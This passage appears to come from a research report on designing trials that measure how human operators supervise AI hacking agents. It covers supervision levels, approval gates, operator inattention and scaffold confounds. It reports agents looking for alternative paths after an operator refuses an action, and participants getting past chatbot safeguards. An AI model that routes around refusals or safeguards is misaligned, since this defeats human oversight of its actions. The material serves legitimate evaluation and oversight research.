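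Robotics researchers have studied how many machines one person can direct. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper about search-and-rescue robots, proposed a simple equation:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can control at once, estimated by dividing activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot works usefully after an instruction, and interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it each time. An agent that works for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention has a fan-out of six, as in the invented example.

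Interaction time includes noticing which machine needs help, remembering what it was doing and working out what is wrong, as well as typing an instruction. With more machines there is more to monitor and remember, so interaction time rises and the equation can overestimate fan-out. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common models did overestimate it. A robot's ability sets only the upper limit, and the number a person actually manages also depends on how long she thinks the robot can work without her. A novice who gives each agent a new instruction after ten minutes, when it could have worked for 30, can direct two agents instead of six.

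To estimate fan-out, Olsen and Wood gave people more robots than they could control and counted how many were active on average. A hacking study could give each operator a long queue of targets, which would also keep her from running out of work. Activity is harder to judge than in their simulation, where a robot that had stopped moving was idle. A stuck agent may keep issuing commands, so completed steps of an attack chain are a better sign of progress.

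Researchers also need to define what counts as a target before the trial begins. Anthropic describes an actor who attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, which is a count of attempts, not successful break-ins. In another case, an attacker breached one software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, which could count as one target or 200.

### Whether human trials are still needed

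Recruiting people may seem hardly worthwhile if agents can succeed alone. When an agent solves 95% of tasks by itself, an operator can raise the success rate by at most 5 percentage points. Human trials are also slow. By the time RAND published its chatbot trial, an agent could already solve the same challenges. Researchers can repeat autonomous runs for each new model at much lower cost.

This objection seems largely right for tasks that an agent nearly always completes. The reason to run human trials is to study the parts of an attack that current tests leave out or that agents still fail.

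The need to test agents both with and without operators is clearest on hard tasks. If an agent working alone succeeds on 60% of them, operators could add up to 40 percentage points, but autonomous runs can't measure how much they add. Agents may also need more help from operators when defenders respond to them.

CTFs also leave out choosing targets and checking what the agent finds, which people often do in real attacks. A trial could include both by letting operators choose among twenty simulated companies that differ in value and difficulty, then scoring what they obtain.

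People may not be choosing targets and checking findings for much longer. One group in Anthropic's report had automated reconnaissance that added new targets from its own findings, and another attacker's system automatically re-tested whether the access it had found worked. Even where people choose the targets, they may not choose well. To test whether they do, a trial would need an autonomous arm in which the agent also selects its targets and checks its findings.

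Probably the strongest reason to keep studying human operators is that one person may direct many agents at once. Autonomous runs can show what each additional agent achieves unattended, but not how many agents a person can usefully supervise or which ones to help.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend making studies of human–AI interaction a standard part of cyber assessments. Researchers could do this without running a full trial for every new model. They could begin with repeated autonomous runs and recruit operators only for tasks that the agent often fails or that involve choosing targets, checking results or managing several agents. They should then run the agent alone again on those tasks. Some of its earlier failures will have been bad luck, so using the first runs as the baseline would credit operators with improvement that was due to chance.

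## Defining how much the human supervises

A directed-agent arm needs a written rule for what its operators may do, because two trials could both have a "human in the loop" and test entirely different things. In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, the phrase means people who chat with a model and run the commands themselves. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), it means a person who approves the AI's actions. In *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), which covers teams that watch networks for attacks, it means analysts who step in only in exceptional cases.

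A person can also run every command without directing the attack. Lovelace et al. (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested an older version of PentestGPT, which plans security tests and proposes commands for a person to run. Their operator ran each command and returned the full output, but did not choose actions, correct the model or change the plan. A usable rule therefore has to cover decisions and execution separately.

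### Five levels that researchers can assign

A supervision level is a written rule for which decisions the operator makes and which the agent makes. Five levels cover most arrangements a hacking study might compare. At every level, the researchers write a standard task text that states the objective.

| Level | Who sets the goal | Who plans | Who executes | Who approves | Who supplies knowledge | Who may interrupt |
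|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The person, from the task text | The person, with the model's advice | The person | The person, by choosing what to run | Both | Nothing runs without the person |
| Approval of every step | The task text | The agent | The agent | The operator, before each action | The agent | The operator, only by refusing |
| Approval at gates | The task text | The agent | The agent | The operator, at fixed points | The agent, plus short notes from the operator | The operator, only at gates |
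| Free supervision | The task text, which the operator may change | The agent, unless the operator changes the plan | The agent | Nobody has to | Both | The operator, at any time |
| No intervention | The task text | The agent | The agent | Nobody | The agent | Nobody, except for a safety stop |

In the bakery example, the agent found a decoy and presented it as the flag. With no intervention, it submits the decoy. An operator who approves every step could block the submission but couldn't tell the agent why. At a gate, she could add a note that the string looks wrong for this competition. Under free supervision, she could also have stepped in before the agent found the decoy and told it to search the backup more carefully.

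The levels can't be ranked by how much the human is involved. An operator under free supervision might send 40 messages or none, while one at gates has to answer every time the agent stops. Researchers should therefore compare the levels as separate conditions and not assume that results will rise or fall steadily from one to the next.

Separating the operator's power to refuse actions from the power to advise the agent helps explain any uplift. If operators at gates raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, they might have done so by stopping bad actions, which takes some judgement, or by telling the agent where to look, which may take real expertise. A version of the gate arm in which operators can answer only "yes" or "no" would distinguish the two.

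### How these levels compare with published scales

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts autonomy scales by whether they are based on the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. Scales based on the user's role suit a trial best, because researchers can assign that role, whereas the agent's performance is part of what they are trying to measure.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Their "operator" plans the work and calls on the agent for help, a role close to that of participants in the chat arm and unlike that of the operators in this kind of study.

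Two scales are specific to security. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapts the levels used for self-driving cars into a scale from 0 (no tools) to 5 (full autonomy), based mainly on whether the system can plan, scan, exploit and mitigate by itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses levels L0 to L4 and sets a maximum level for each class of action, so an agent might scan freely but need approval to change anything. It also separates the operator, who approves actions, from the supervisor, who decides which actions need approval, a role the researchers fill in a trial.

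| Supervision level | Feng and colleagues | Mayoral-Vilches | *Builder, Defender, Breaker* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Level 1, user as operator | Level 2, AI-assisted | L0, manual |
| Approval of every step | No clear match | Level 3 at most | L2, approved autonomy |
| Approval at gates | Level 4, user as approver | Level 3 at most | L2 at the gates, higher between them |
| Free supervision | Level 2 or 3, user as collaborator or consultant | Level 4 at most | Between L2 and L4 |
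| No intervention | Level 5, user as observer | Depends on the system | L4, full autonomy |

The matches are approximate. Mayoral-Vilches holds that a system is not at level 5 if a human can veto any of its actions. Level 5 also requires the system to handle every security task in all conditions, so solving a CTF without a human would not be enough. His scale describes products, and a trial could use the same product in four of its five conditions.

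Feng and colleagues also propose an "assisted evaluation" to find the least human involvement an agent needs. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person helps a little in the next round, then more in later rounds, until the agent reaches that rate. This takes few resources and is a reasonable way to pilot a study, but it would overstate what supervision adds, because the agent gets another attempt in each round and the human helper learns the tasks.

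Operators probably shouldn't see any of these scales. In the pilot survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), software developers found the five user roles difficult and slow to interpret, and the researchers replaced them with a simpler scale. An instruction such as "you may answer yes or no when the agent stops" is easier to follow than "act as an approver".

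### A protocol for approval at gates

An approval gate is a fixed point where the agent must wait for the operator's consent. The protocol below is a starting point for a gate-approval arm, and researchers would need to adjust its limits after a pilot.

1. The agent and the operator receive the same standard task text. The operator adds nothing before the run starts.
2. The scaffold pauses the agent before it carries out its first plan, contacts a new part of the network, uses a newly found password or key, runs a command on the study's list of destructive commands, or submits an answer. It also pauses the agent after 30 minutes without a gate.
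3. At each gate, the agent shows on one screen what it has found, what it wants to do next and why.
4. The operator approves or refuses, and may add a note of up to 50 words. The note may explain a problem or suggest a direction, but may not contain commands or code.
5. An approval covers the proposed work until the next gate. A refusal covers the proposed action and any other way of getting the same result, unless the operator approves one at a later gate.
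6. The agent waits for an answer. Silence never counts as approval, and waiting counts towards the time limit.
7. The operator may write up to six notes in a run. Approvals and refusals have no limit.
8. Between gates, the operator may read the agent's log but cannot send it anything. The operator or a researcher may stop the run if the agent leaves the test network.
9. A technician may restart a hung process under the same rules in every agent arm, but may not discuss the task.
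10. The scaffold saves every gate screen, answer and note.

The scaffold enforces the gates because an agent may not recognise which of its actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues raise this problem for agents that seek approval. The 30-minute gate lets the operator help an agent that is stuck and would otherwise never reach the next gate.

The first gate covers a plan because people seem to review plans more carefully than commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in deployed products show a single raw command, which gives the user very little to judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. This difference may be partly because plans need changing more often, while most commands are harmless. Even so,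 an operator is more likely to contribute something when reviewing a plan than when reviewing the two-hundredth command.

The rule on refusals addresses a problem described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. Agents are designed to look for another path when a user denies a request. If a refusal covered only one exact command, an agent could use a slightly different one to reach the result the operator had tried to prevent.

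With too many gates, the operator would be back to approving every step. If a range has 50 machines and the agent stops before contacting each one, the operator has to answer 50 nearly identical questions. The protocol therefore pauses the agent at each new part of the network rather than at each new machine.

### Supervision rules in the CSAW competition

The organisers of CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity event, had to write supervision rules for a competition and check that teams followed them. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* describes the three levels of supervision they defined. Human-in-the-loop teams talked to a model and ran the tools themselves. Teams with an autonomous framework could set up, start, stop and watch an agent, but could not edit its prompts or enter commands while it worked. Hybrid teams combined the two approaches and had to mark where work passed between person and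 agent.

Human-in-the-loop teams had to submit complete conversation logs and a short report on their strategy. Autonomous teams had to submit their code and an unaltered record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results. Hybrid teams had to submit both kinds of record. The judges gave no credit for a correct flag unless the record showed how the team had reached it. They rejected one submission that contained several sensible steps but ended with a script that only printed the flag, because they couldn't tell where the flag had come from. Over two years, they identified eight invalid submissions.

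In the 2025 standard track, teams had ten days to attempt 16 challenges.

| Level | Teams | Mean solved | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | 17 | 2.7 | 2 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous framework | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 9 | 5–9 |

The first average may be too low. The paper's counts for individual challenges add up to 54 solves by the 17 human-in-the-loop teams, or 3.2 per team, which would narrow the gap a little.

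The gap also depended on the type of challenge. On reverse engineering, hybrid teams averaged 44%, human-in-the-loop teams 12% and autonomous teams zero. On web challenges, autonomous teams led with 50%, followed by hybrid teams with 33% and human-in-the-loop teams with 29%. This could mean that people help agents understand unfamiliar programs but add less to the repetitive testing of websites. However, there were so few autonomous and hybrid teams that one strong or weak team could have produced the whole pattern.

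The researchers warn against attributing the higher scores to autonomy, because teams chose how to work. They plan to compare human-in-the-loop and agent runs within the same team, which would remove most of the differences in experience and skill.

The results also leave out teams that solved nothing. Of 75 registered teams, 38 took part, and the averages include only the 22 with at least one valid solve. If the other 16 had all tried to build agents and failed, agent and hybrid teams would average 1.6 solves, fewer than the human-in-the-loop teams. That is an extreme case, especially since a team could count as taking part by posting one message in the event's chat server. A randomised trial would avoid the problem by counting everyone it assigned to a level, including people who never got the agent to work.

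The scoring rules may also have influenced the teams. Solved challenges made up only 30% of the 2025 score and creativity 50%, and autonomous or customised systems could earn a bonus of up to 25% even without solving anything. Some teams may have built agents for the bonus when another approach would have solved more challenges. Teams could also change approach between challenges, so a single label for a team may cover several approaches.

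A single message from a person can turn an autonomous run into a supervised one. One team submitted a run as autonomous, but during the run an expert had sent the agent a prompt naming the weaknesses to look for and explaining how to exploit them, which was the hardest part of the task. The agent then recovered the flag. The judges disqualified the run because they could not separate what the agent had discovered from what the person had told it.

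A randomised trial generally shouldn't throw out a run that breaks the rules, as a competition can, because dropping runs after seeing what happened in them makes the arms less comparable. The researchers should record the violation and keep the run in its original arm.

Comparisons of successive products have a similar weakness. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from "AI-guided humans" to "human-guided AI". On 23 CTF challenges, PentestGPT with a person running its commands solved 48%, the agent framework CAI solved 83%, and CAI with an added game-theory module solved all of them. Most of the team works at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. The software changed along with the human's role, and the guidance added in the last step came from an algorithm. The results therefore show that the systems improved, but they can't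 isolate the effect of reduced human supervision.

### Direction hidden in the task description

Humans can give an agent a great deal of direction before a run begins. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the cloud security company Wiz and the AI testing laboratory Irregular, describes tests on ten practice websites, each modelled on a real vulnerability. The testers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they pointed an agent at one website and told it to find a vulnerability there, the models solved nine of the ten challenges, though they solved three of those nine in only 30% to 60% of runs.

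The testers then gave agents the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to look for vulnerabilities anywhere on it. The agents no longer solved all nine challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and often failed to follow up promising leads. Nobody intervened in either test, so both would count as autonomous, even though the difference in results came from a human decision about where the agents should look.

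In a trial, a narrow task description can do the operator's job and make operators look useless. The figures below are invented.

| What the task text names | Agent alone | Agent with operator | Operator contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vulnerable website | 90% | 92% | +2 points |
| Only the company's network | 55% | 80% | +25 points |

A study that used only the first text would find that operators add almost nothing, because someone had already chosen the target and the study would credit that work to the agent. Researchers can instead assign the two texts at random within each supervision level. If they can use only one, it should contain no more than an attacker would know at the start.

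Even the existence of a flag is a form of direction, because it signals to an agent that there is something to find and when to stop. Without such a signal, Wiz and Irregular's agents tended to report false findings and exaggerate minor ones.

Human direction can also mislead an agent. The same two companies describe an investigation of a real security incident in which they gave an agent a few web directories from an earlier scan (three in Irregular's version of the article, about five in Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*). The agent spent an hour and about 500 tool calls on them and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a broader scan and found the exposed service in about five minutes. The comparison favors the human, who had watched the agent fail and used a word list almost six times as long. Still, an agent that starts with partial results may treat them as the limits of the search.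 An operator's well-meant note could have the same effect, so trials should save everything the agent receives, including files.

### How much human work each method takes

Human effort can also come after the run, as AISI found when it tested its own cloud platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, which used a staging copy of the platform. The team assumed that the attacker already had a researcher's ordinary access. It tried three methods, each of which took more human time to set up than the one before. First, it asked a coding agent to review the source code. Second, it ran an autonomous agent inside the environment. Third, a security researcher directed a coding agent, approved each action before it ran, and pursued the best leads by hand.

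The source code review was the easiest to start but took the most human time overall. It produced the largest number of serious-looking reports, but many described problems that were minor or impossible to exploit. Only experienced engineers who knew the code could sort the reports. A study that timed only the start of each run would have wrongly ranked this method as needing the least human time. Researchers should add up the time people spend preparing and supervising each run and checking its results.

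The autonomous agent and the researcher with a coding agent found the same serious flaw, which took five linked steps to exploit. One model found that attack for under £150 in tokens. The exercise can't show whether approving each action improved the result, because the methods also differed in software and in what the agent could see. The third method didn't isolate the effect of approval either, since the researcher also did part of the attack. In a trial, sharing the work this way would be a separate supervision level, with its own rule about which tasks the person may take over.

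### How supervision levels drift

Operators don't always supervise as a rule intends, and the clearest risk in an approval arm is that they stop reading the prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

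Anthropic published these figures to support a feature that replaces most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve carelessly. The testers also had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects. But other studies also suggest that people approve carelessly. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. In a small user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button simply to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that people can approve repeatedly because they are tired or under pressure to finish, not necessarily because they trust the agent more.

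Suppose 40% of an agent's runs fail because of one bad action, and refusing that action would save the run. Operators who catch every such action would raise the success rate by 40 percentage points. If they catch 13.6%, they would raise it by about five. The gain could be even smaller, because a real mistake may be harder to spot than an obviously destructive command. With inattentive operators, the approval arm would be almost the same as an autonomous arm, except for the delays.

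Whether this is a flaw depends on the trial's purpose. To estimate what attackers would achieve with a tool that requires constant approval, researchers should let operators behave naturally, because real attackers will also stop reading. To learn how much an attentive person can improve an agent, researchers need evidence that the operators were paying attention. They should choose one of these aims before the trial, or they could mistake results from bored operators for evidence that human judgement adds nothing.

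Operators in chat arms can also supervise less than intended. Before the university contest in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, most participants said they preferred to understand commands before running them. But they usually ran the assistant's suggestions straight away, typically replying with the output within 23 seconds, and rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after reviewing them. Even people who reported a lot of experience did this. A reviewer who had written the challenges thought that such users were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer, which is the arrangement Lovelace et al. imposed deliberately.

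CSAW's logs suggest the same. A language model judge labelled 29 of 48 human-in-the-loop conversations as "AI-Dependent", meaning that the model led the problem-solving. These conversations averaged fewer than two rounds, compared with about ten where people and models reasoned together. If most chat users let the model decide, the gap between the chat and directed-agent arms mainly measures the time people save and the errors they avoid by not copying commands back and forth, and is a poor measure of the value of human decisions.

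The Decoder, citing Anthropic's data, reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share grows as they gain experience. An operator in a long trial could therefore supervise differently in the last week than in the first. Randomising task order would stop this change from making the later tasks look easier or harder than they are.

### Training operators and checking that they follow the rules

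Software can prevent many breaches of the supervision rules. In an arm that requires approval of every step, the interface should have no "always allow" button, and in a yes-or-no arm it should have no text box. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) shows that researchers can turn such rules into experimental conditions. It compares approval of each action, automated review and rules that users set in advance, using a simulated agent that deliberately goes beyond its instructions.

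Operators still need practice, because software can't ensure that they use their permissions well. At the university contest, participants watched a two-minute video about the chat assistant. Those with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave it, compared with 27% for those with little. This suggests that a short demonstration leaves large differences between users. Training might not close the gap, though, because participants with more AI experience often knew more about security too.

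An hour of training would probably be enough for most trials. Each operator could complete two practice runs on tasks unrelated to the study, one where they have to refuse a bad plan and one where they have to leave the agent alone because it is making slow progress. Operators should begin the trial only after they can use every permitted control and explain what a refusal covers. The training should teach the interface and the rules but no hacking, so that novices remain novices. The unaided and chat arms need equally long training with their own tools.

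During the trial, researchers can check whether operators are paying attention as Anthropic did, by changing the text of one prompt. At a chosen gate, they would show the operator a plan that clearly breaks the task rules, such as one to attack a machine outside the test network. The scaffold would block this plan whatever the operator answered, then restore the real one. If 40 operators each see one planted plan and 12 refuse it, the researchers should report the arm's supervision as mostly nominal, though a single check is weak evidence about any one operator.

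An operator who spots a planted plan may read everything more carefully afterwards, and so supervise better than they otherwise would have. Planted plans are therefore safer in a separate run at the end of a session, when operators are also most likely to be tired. That run shouldn't count towards the success rate.

Researchers also need to know who made the decisions in ordinary runs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes an AI classifier that lists the meaningful decisions in a session and attributes each to the user or to Claude. Across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, it attributed to users around 70% of decisions about what to do and 20% of decisions about how to do it. The same method could show whether operators at gates left the planning to the agent. Human reviewers should check a sample of the classifier's results. In the CSAW study,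 human reviewers agreed with the AI judge on 12 of 15 conversations, and the disagreements were between neighbouring categories, which a trial most needs to tell apart.

A cap on the number of messages does not limit what each one conveys, as the single prompt in the disqualified CSAW run showed. The gate protocol therefore also restricts length and bans commands, but an expert could still name the right weakness in five words. A trial meant to measure judgement without expertise must limit the operator to yes-or-no answers, while one meant to measure everything an operator can add must allow useful hints.

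A cap can also change behaviour, because an operator with one note left may save it for an emergency and never send it. Researchers could use a pilot to find a limit that few operators reach, then report how many reached it in the trial. Free supervision should have no cap on messages, because a real attacker has none. A limit on total operator time is enough, and it should be the same for every operator who attempts a given task.

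## Keeping models, tools and permissions equal between arms

In the invented trial, novices succeeded 45 percentage points more often when they directed an agent than when they used a chatbot. We can attribute that whole gain to handing over execution only if the two arms are otherwise alike. Agents usually come with extra tools, a longer memory and a lot of engineering, any of which could raise the success rate.

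Researchers need to decide which differences between arms are part of what they are testing. The agent's ability to run commands is one of them, because without it the agent would be a chatbot. Researchers can equalise most of the other differences and measure the rest.

### What else changes when an agent replaces a chatbot

Each difference below could bias the directed-agent arm's lead over the chat arm.

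| Difference | Likely bias in the agent's lead | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Too large if the agent has the better model | Fix the same version and settings in both arms |
| Command execution | None, since this is the change under test | Leave it different, and log copying errors in the chat arm |
| Installed tools | Too large if only the agent's machine has security software | Give both arms identical machines |
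| Internet access | Too large if only the agent can search, too small if only people can | Give every arm the same access |
| Memory | Too large if the agent keeps notes and the chatbot forgets | Add the same notes and automatic summaries to the chatbot |
| Token budget | Too small if a low cap stops the agent early, too large if chat users run out first | Match working time, and report several agent budgets |
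| Retries | Too large if the agent can restart or submit more answers | Set the same limits in both arms |
| Refusals | Either way | Use the same safeguards, and count refusals |
| Prompt engineering | Too large if experts tuned only the agent | Spend equal effort on both, using practice tasks |

The same product name can refer to different models. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from different points in its development. The later version completed a range called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A company could make a similar change to a chatbot halfway through a trial, so researchers should use a fixed version that the developer agrees not to update. A newer model can also bias the result the other way, since AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10%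 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

Faults in the software are harder to equalise. AISI warns that bugs can interfere with an agent's work and make its success rate understate its ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of agent runs for refusals and faulty tool use, among other things. A trial needs the same review of its chat logs. If researchers look for bugs only in the agent arm, they will fix only those, and the agent arm's lead will grow for reasons unrelated to who runs the commands.

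### How much a scaffold can change the result

A scaffold combines memory, tools, retries and prompts. The best evidence of how much the scaffold matters comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026). A penetration test is an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. In this study, ten professionals and several agents attempted a penetration test of a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to ten hours.

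Lin and colleagues built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. Its supervisor model keeps a task list, writes notes and starts sub-agents, each with instructions for its own job. Another module tries to reproduce every finding before ARTEMIS submits it. When the supervisor signals that it has finished, the scaffold summarises the work and starts a new session.

Each valid finding earned points for its severity and for the technical difficulty of discovering and exploiting it. ARTEMIS, running a mix of models, came second overall and outscored nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 submissions (82%) were valid. It would have come third if ranked by number of valid findings.

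Five of the scaffolds ran GPT-5, so their results show what happens when the scaffold changes and the model doesn't.

| Scaffold, all with GPT-5 | Valid findings | Score | How long it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | 16 hours, with the first 10 scored |
| Codex | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | Under 20 minutes |
| CyAgent | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | Just under 2 hours |
| Incalmo | None | 0 | Stalled early |
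| MAPTA | None | 0 | Refused the task |

GPT-5 finished seventh of the 15 ranked entrants when run in ARTEMIS and last when run in CyAgent. A study that gave its operators CyAgent could conclude that GPT-5 agents are worse than any professional, while the same study with ARTEMIS would find them about average. The gap in valid findings was smaller, with six in ARTEMIS and four in CyAgent.

Some of the gap between ARTEMIS and Codex probably comes from ARTEMIS working longer. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes, so its score is weak evidence of what it might have found in ten hours. If researchers restarted Codex until it had used as many tokens as ARTEMIS, they could separate the effect of better engineering from the effect of more work.

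The gap also depended on the task. On Cybench, a set of CTFs, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of challenges in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. A pilot on short CTFs could therefore miss how much the choice of scaffold matters on a large network.

Changing the model within ARTEMIS made at least as much difference as changing the scaffold. In ARTEMIS, a mix of models scored 42 points more than GPT-5, while the gap between ARTEMIS and CyAgent was 34 points. Both figures are rough because Lin and colleagues had too few runs and participants for statistical tests.

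Refusals depended on the scaffold too. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, refused the task, but ARTEMIS ran its sub-agents on the same model without a refusal. Using one model in both arms therefore won't equalise refusals. If a chatbot refuses 30% of participants' requests and the agent refuses none, part of the agent's lead comes from looser safeguards. Researchers can test both arms with safeguards switched off, if the developer agrees, or report how often participants in each arm met refusals and how often they got past them.

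The same tools can be more useful to one arm than to another. The agents used the same kind of virtual machine as the professionals, but ARTEMIS could not operate a browser through its graphical interface, and it missed a critical flaw that 80% of the professionals found through a web page. The professionals gave up on an old server because their modern browsers wouldn't load its page, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. A trial should report which tools each arm had and which it used.

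### The human support behind ARTEMIS

Nobody steered ARTEMIS during its scored runs, but people did support it. The researchers gave it a working machine, a login for the network and a list of addresses to attack. One of them watched each run throughout and could stop it, and a member of the university's IT staff watched the network. The IT staff also approved suspicious-looking actions that the university's defences would normally have blocked. The professionals also benefited from those approvals, so the ranking may still be fair, but the task was easier than a real attack would be.

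The team designed a second version of the ARTEMIS scaffold after studying how one of the strongest professionals had worked. If the scored runs used that version, some of ARTEMIS's success came from the team watching an expert attack the same network. This kind of tuning is legitimate in a product, but researchers running a trial should do it on a separate network so that the agent arm doesn't contain expert help that the chat arm lacks.

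Lin and colleagues tested direct hints separately from the main comparison. They chose four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave the GPT-5 version up to two hours at each of five levels of hint. It found every flaw at least once, which suggests that its difficulty was knowing where to look rather than carrying out the attack. It found one flaw with a detailed hint and with a slight one but not with the hint in between, most likely by chance, since it had only one attempt at each level.

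Human support also affects the cost. Model fees were about $18 an hour for the GPT-5 version and $59 for the mixed version, which Lin and colleagues compare with $60 an hour for a professional. These fees don't include paying someone to monitor the agent for safety. An attacker might not bother with a monitor, but a company testing its own network would probably want one.

### Token budgets, retries and "keep going"

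A low token cap can make an agent look much less capable than it is. AISI estimates that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' 80% time horizon on its hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Even 50 million tokens may be too few. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 50 million tokens for each of 71 CTFs, and all ten were still improving when the tokens ran out. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest of the five stopped making progress early, and the newest levelled off after completing most of the attack.

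The cap therefore lowers the directed agent's lead over a chatbot. It can also exaggerate the operator contribution, because a hint that saves the agent ten million tokens helps more when tokens are scarce. Suppose operators raise success from 30% to 50% under a tight cap. With twenty times the budget, the agent might reach 65% alone and 70% with an operator. The operator contribution would then fall from 20 percentage points to 5, even though the operators were just as skilled.

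METR (2026) considers a raw score good enough only when extra spending hardly changes it. Extra spending clearly raises hacking scores a lot, so a study should report success at several budgets. One set of runs with a large budget can provide all of these results. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model five such runs per task and recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The success rate at any smaller budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by then. If four of five runs succeed after 3, 8, 20 and 45 million tokens, and the fifth never does, the success rate is 20% at 5 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 80% at 50 million. The method works less well in the directed-agent arm, because an operator who knew the budget was small would probably step in sooner.

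Matching tokens between chat and agent arms makes little sense. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words, or around 160,000 tokens. An agent's total is not directly comparable, because it counts the growing record again each time the model reads it, but no chat user could use 50 million tokens. Researchers should instead give both arms the same working time and make sure that no chat user hits a usage limit. The agent's ability to work through more text then counts as part of the benefit of handing over execution.

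Money is rarely a good reason for a tight token cap in a human trial. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 for a run with a 50-million-token limit, and under $60 for the most expensive run. By comparison, the ARTEMIS study paid each professional $2,000.

For studies with thousands of runs, the testing company Irregular proposes choosing a cap by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In an invented example, 20 attempts at $2 each produce one success, so the cost per success is $40. It falls to $25 if the attempts cost $10 each and eight succeed, then rises to $60 if they cost $30 each and ten succeed, because the extra money mostly goes on runs that are already stuck. The middle cap is the best value for an ordinary attacker, but a wealthy one may pay for the two extra successes.

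Retries need a separate limit, which should be the same in both arms. In five sets of tasks outside hacking, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit more than one answer raised its score by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added about 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 when it wasn't. A CTF gives this feedback whenever someone submits a flag, so an agent that can submit hundreds of strings automatically has an advantage over a chat user who types each one.

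Agents that stop early can also distort measurements of the operator's contribution. Lin and colleagues note that tools such as Codex and Claude Code often check back with the user long before the work is done. An operator who types only "keep going" could then do much better than an autonomous run that stopped after 20 minutes, but a one-line script could have produced the same improvement. The scaffold in the autonomous arm should therefore send such a message automatically until the agent succeeds or the budget runs out.

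### Crossing the interface with the tools

Sometimes researchers want to measure the effect of tools rather than remove it. They can use a two-by-two design, which randomly assigns participants to a chatbot or an agent and, separately, to basic or full tools. Basic tools might be a plain computer with a browser and a command line, while full tools would add a standard set of security programs, saved notes and searchable documentation. In the chatbot arms, participants run the programs themselves.

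| Invented success rates | Basic tools | Full tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Directed agent | 35% | 70% | +35 |
| Gain from the agent | +15 | +40 | |

A study that compared chat with basic tools against an agent with full tools would report a gain of 50 points. The agent alone accounts for 15 of those points and the full tools alone for 10. The other 25 appear only when an agent has the full tools. Statisticians call these 25 points an interaction, which is the gain from full tools with an agent (35) minus the gain from full tools with chat (10).

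An interaction of this kind is plausible because a novice may not know what most security programs do, while an agent can pick one and run it within seconds. It would also matter for policy, because with these numbers, restricting either agents or the ready-made toolkit would remove most of the gain. Averaging over the table would instead attribute 27.5 points to the agent and 22.5 to the tools, as if the two worked separately. The interaction could be negative if people used the added tool better than agents do, as with the browser in the ARTEMIS study.

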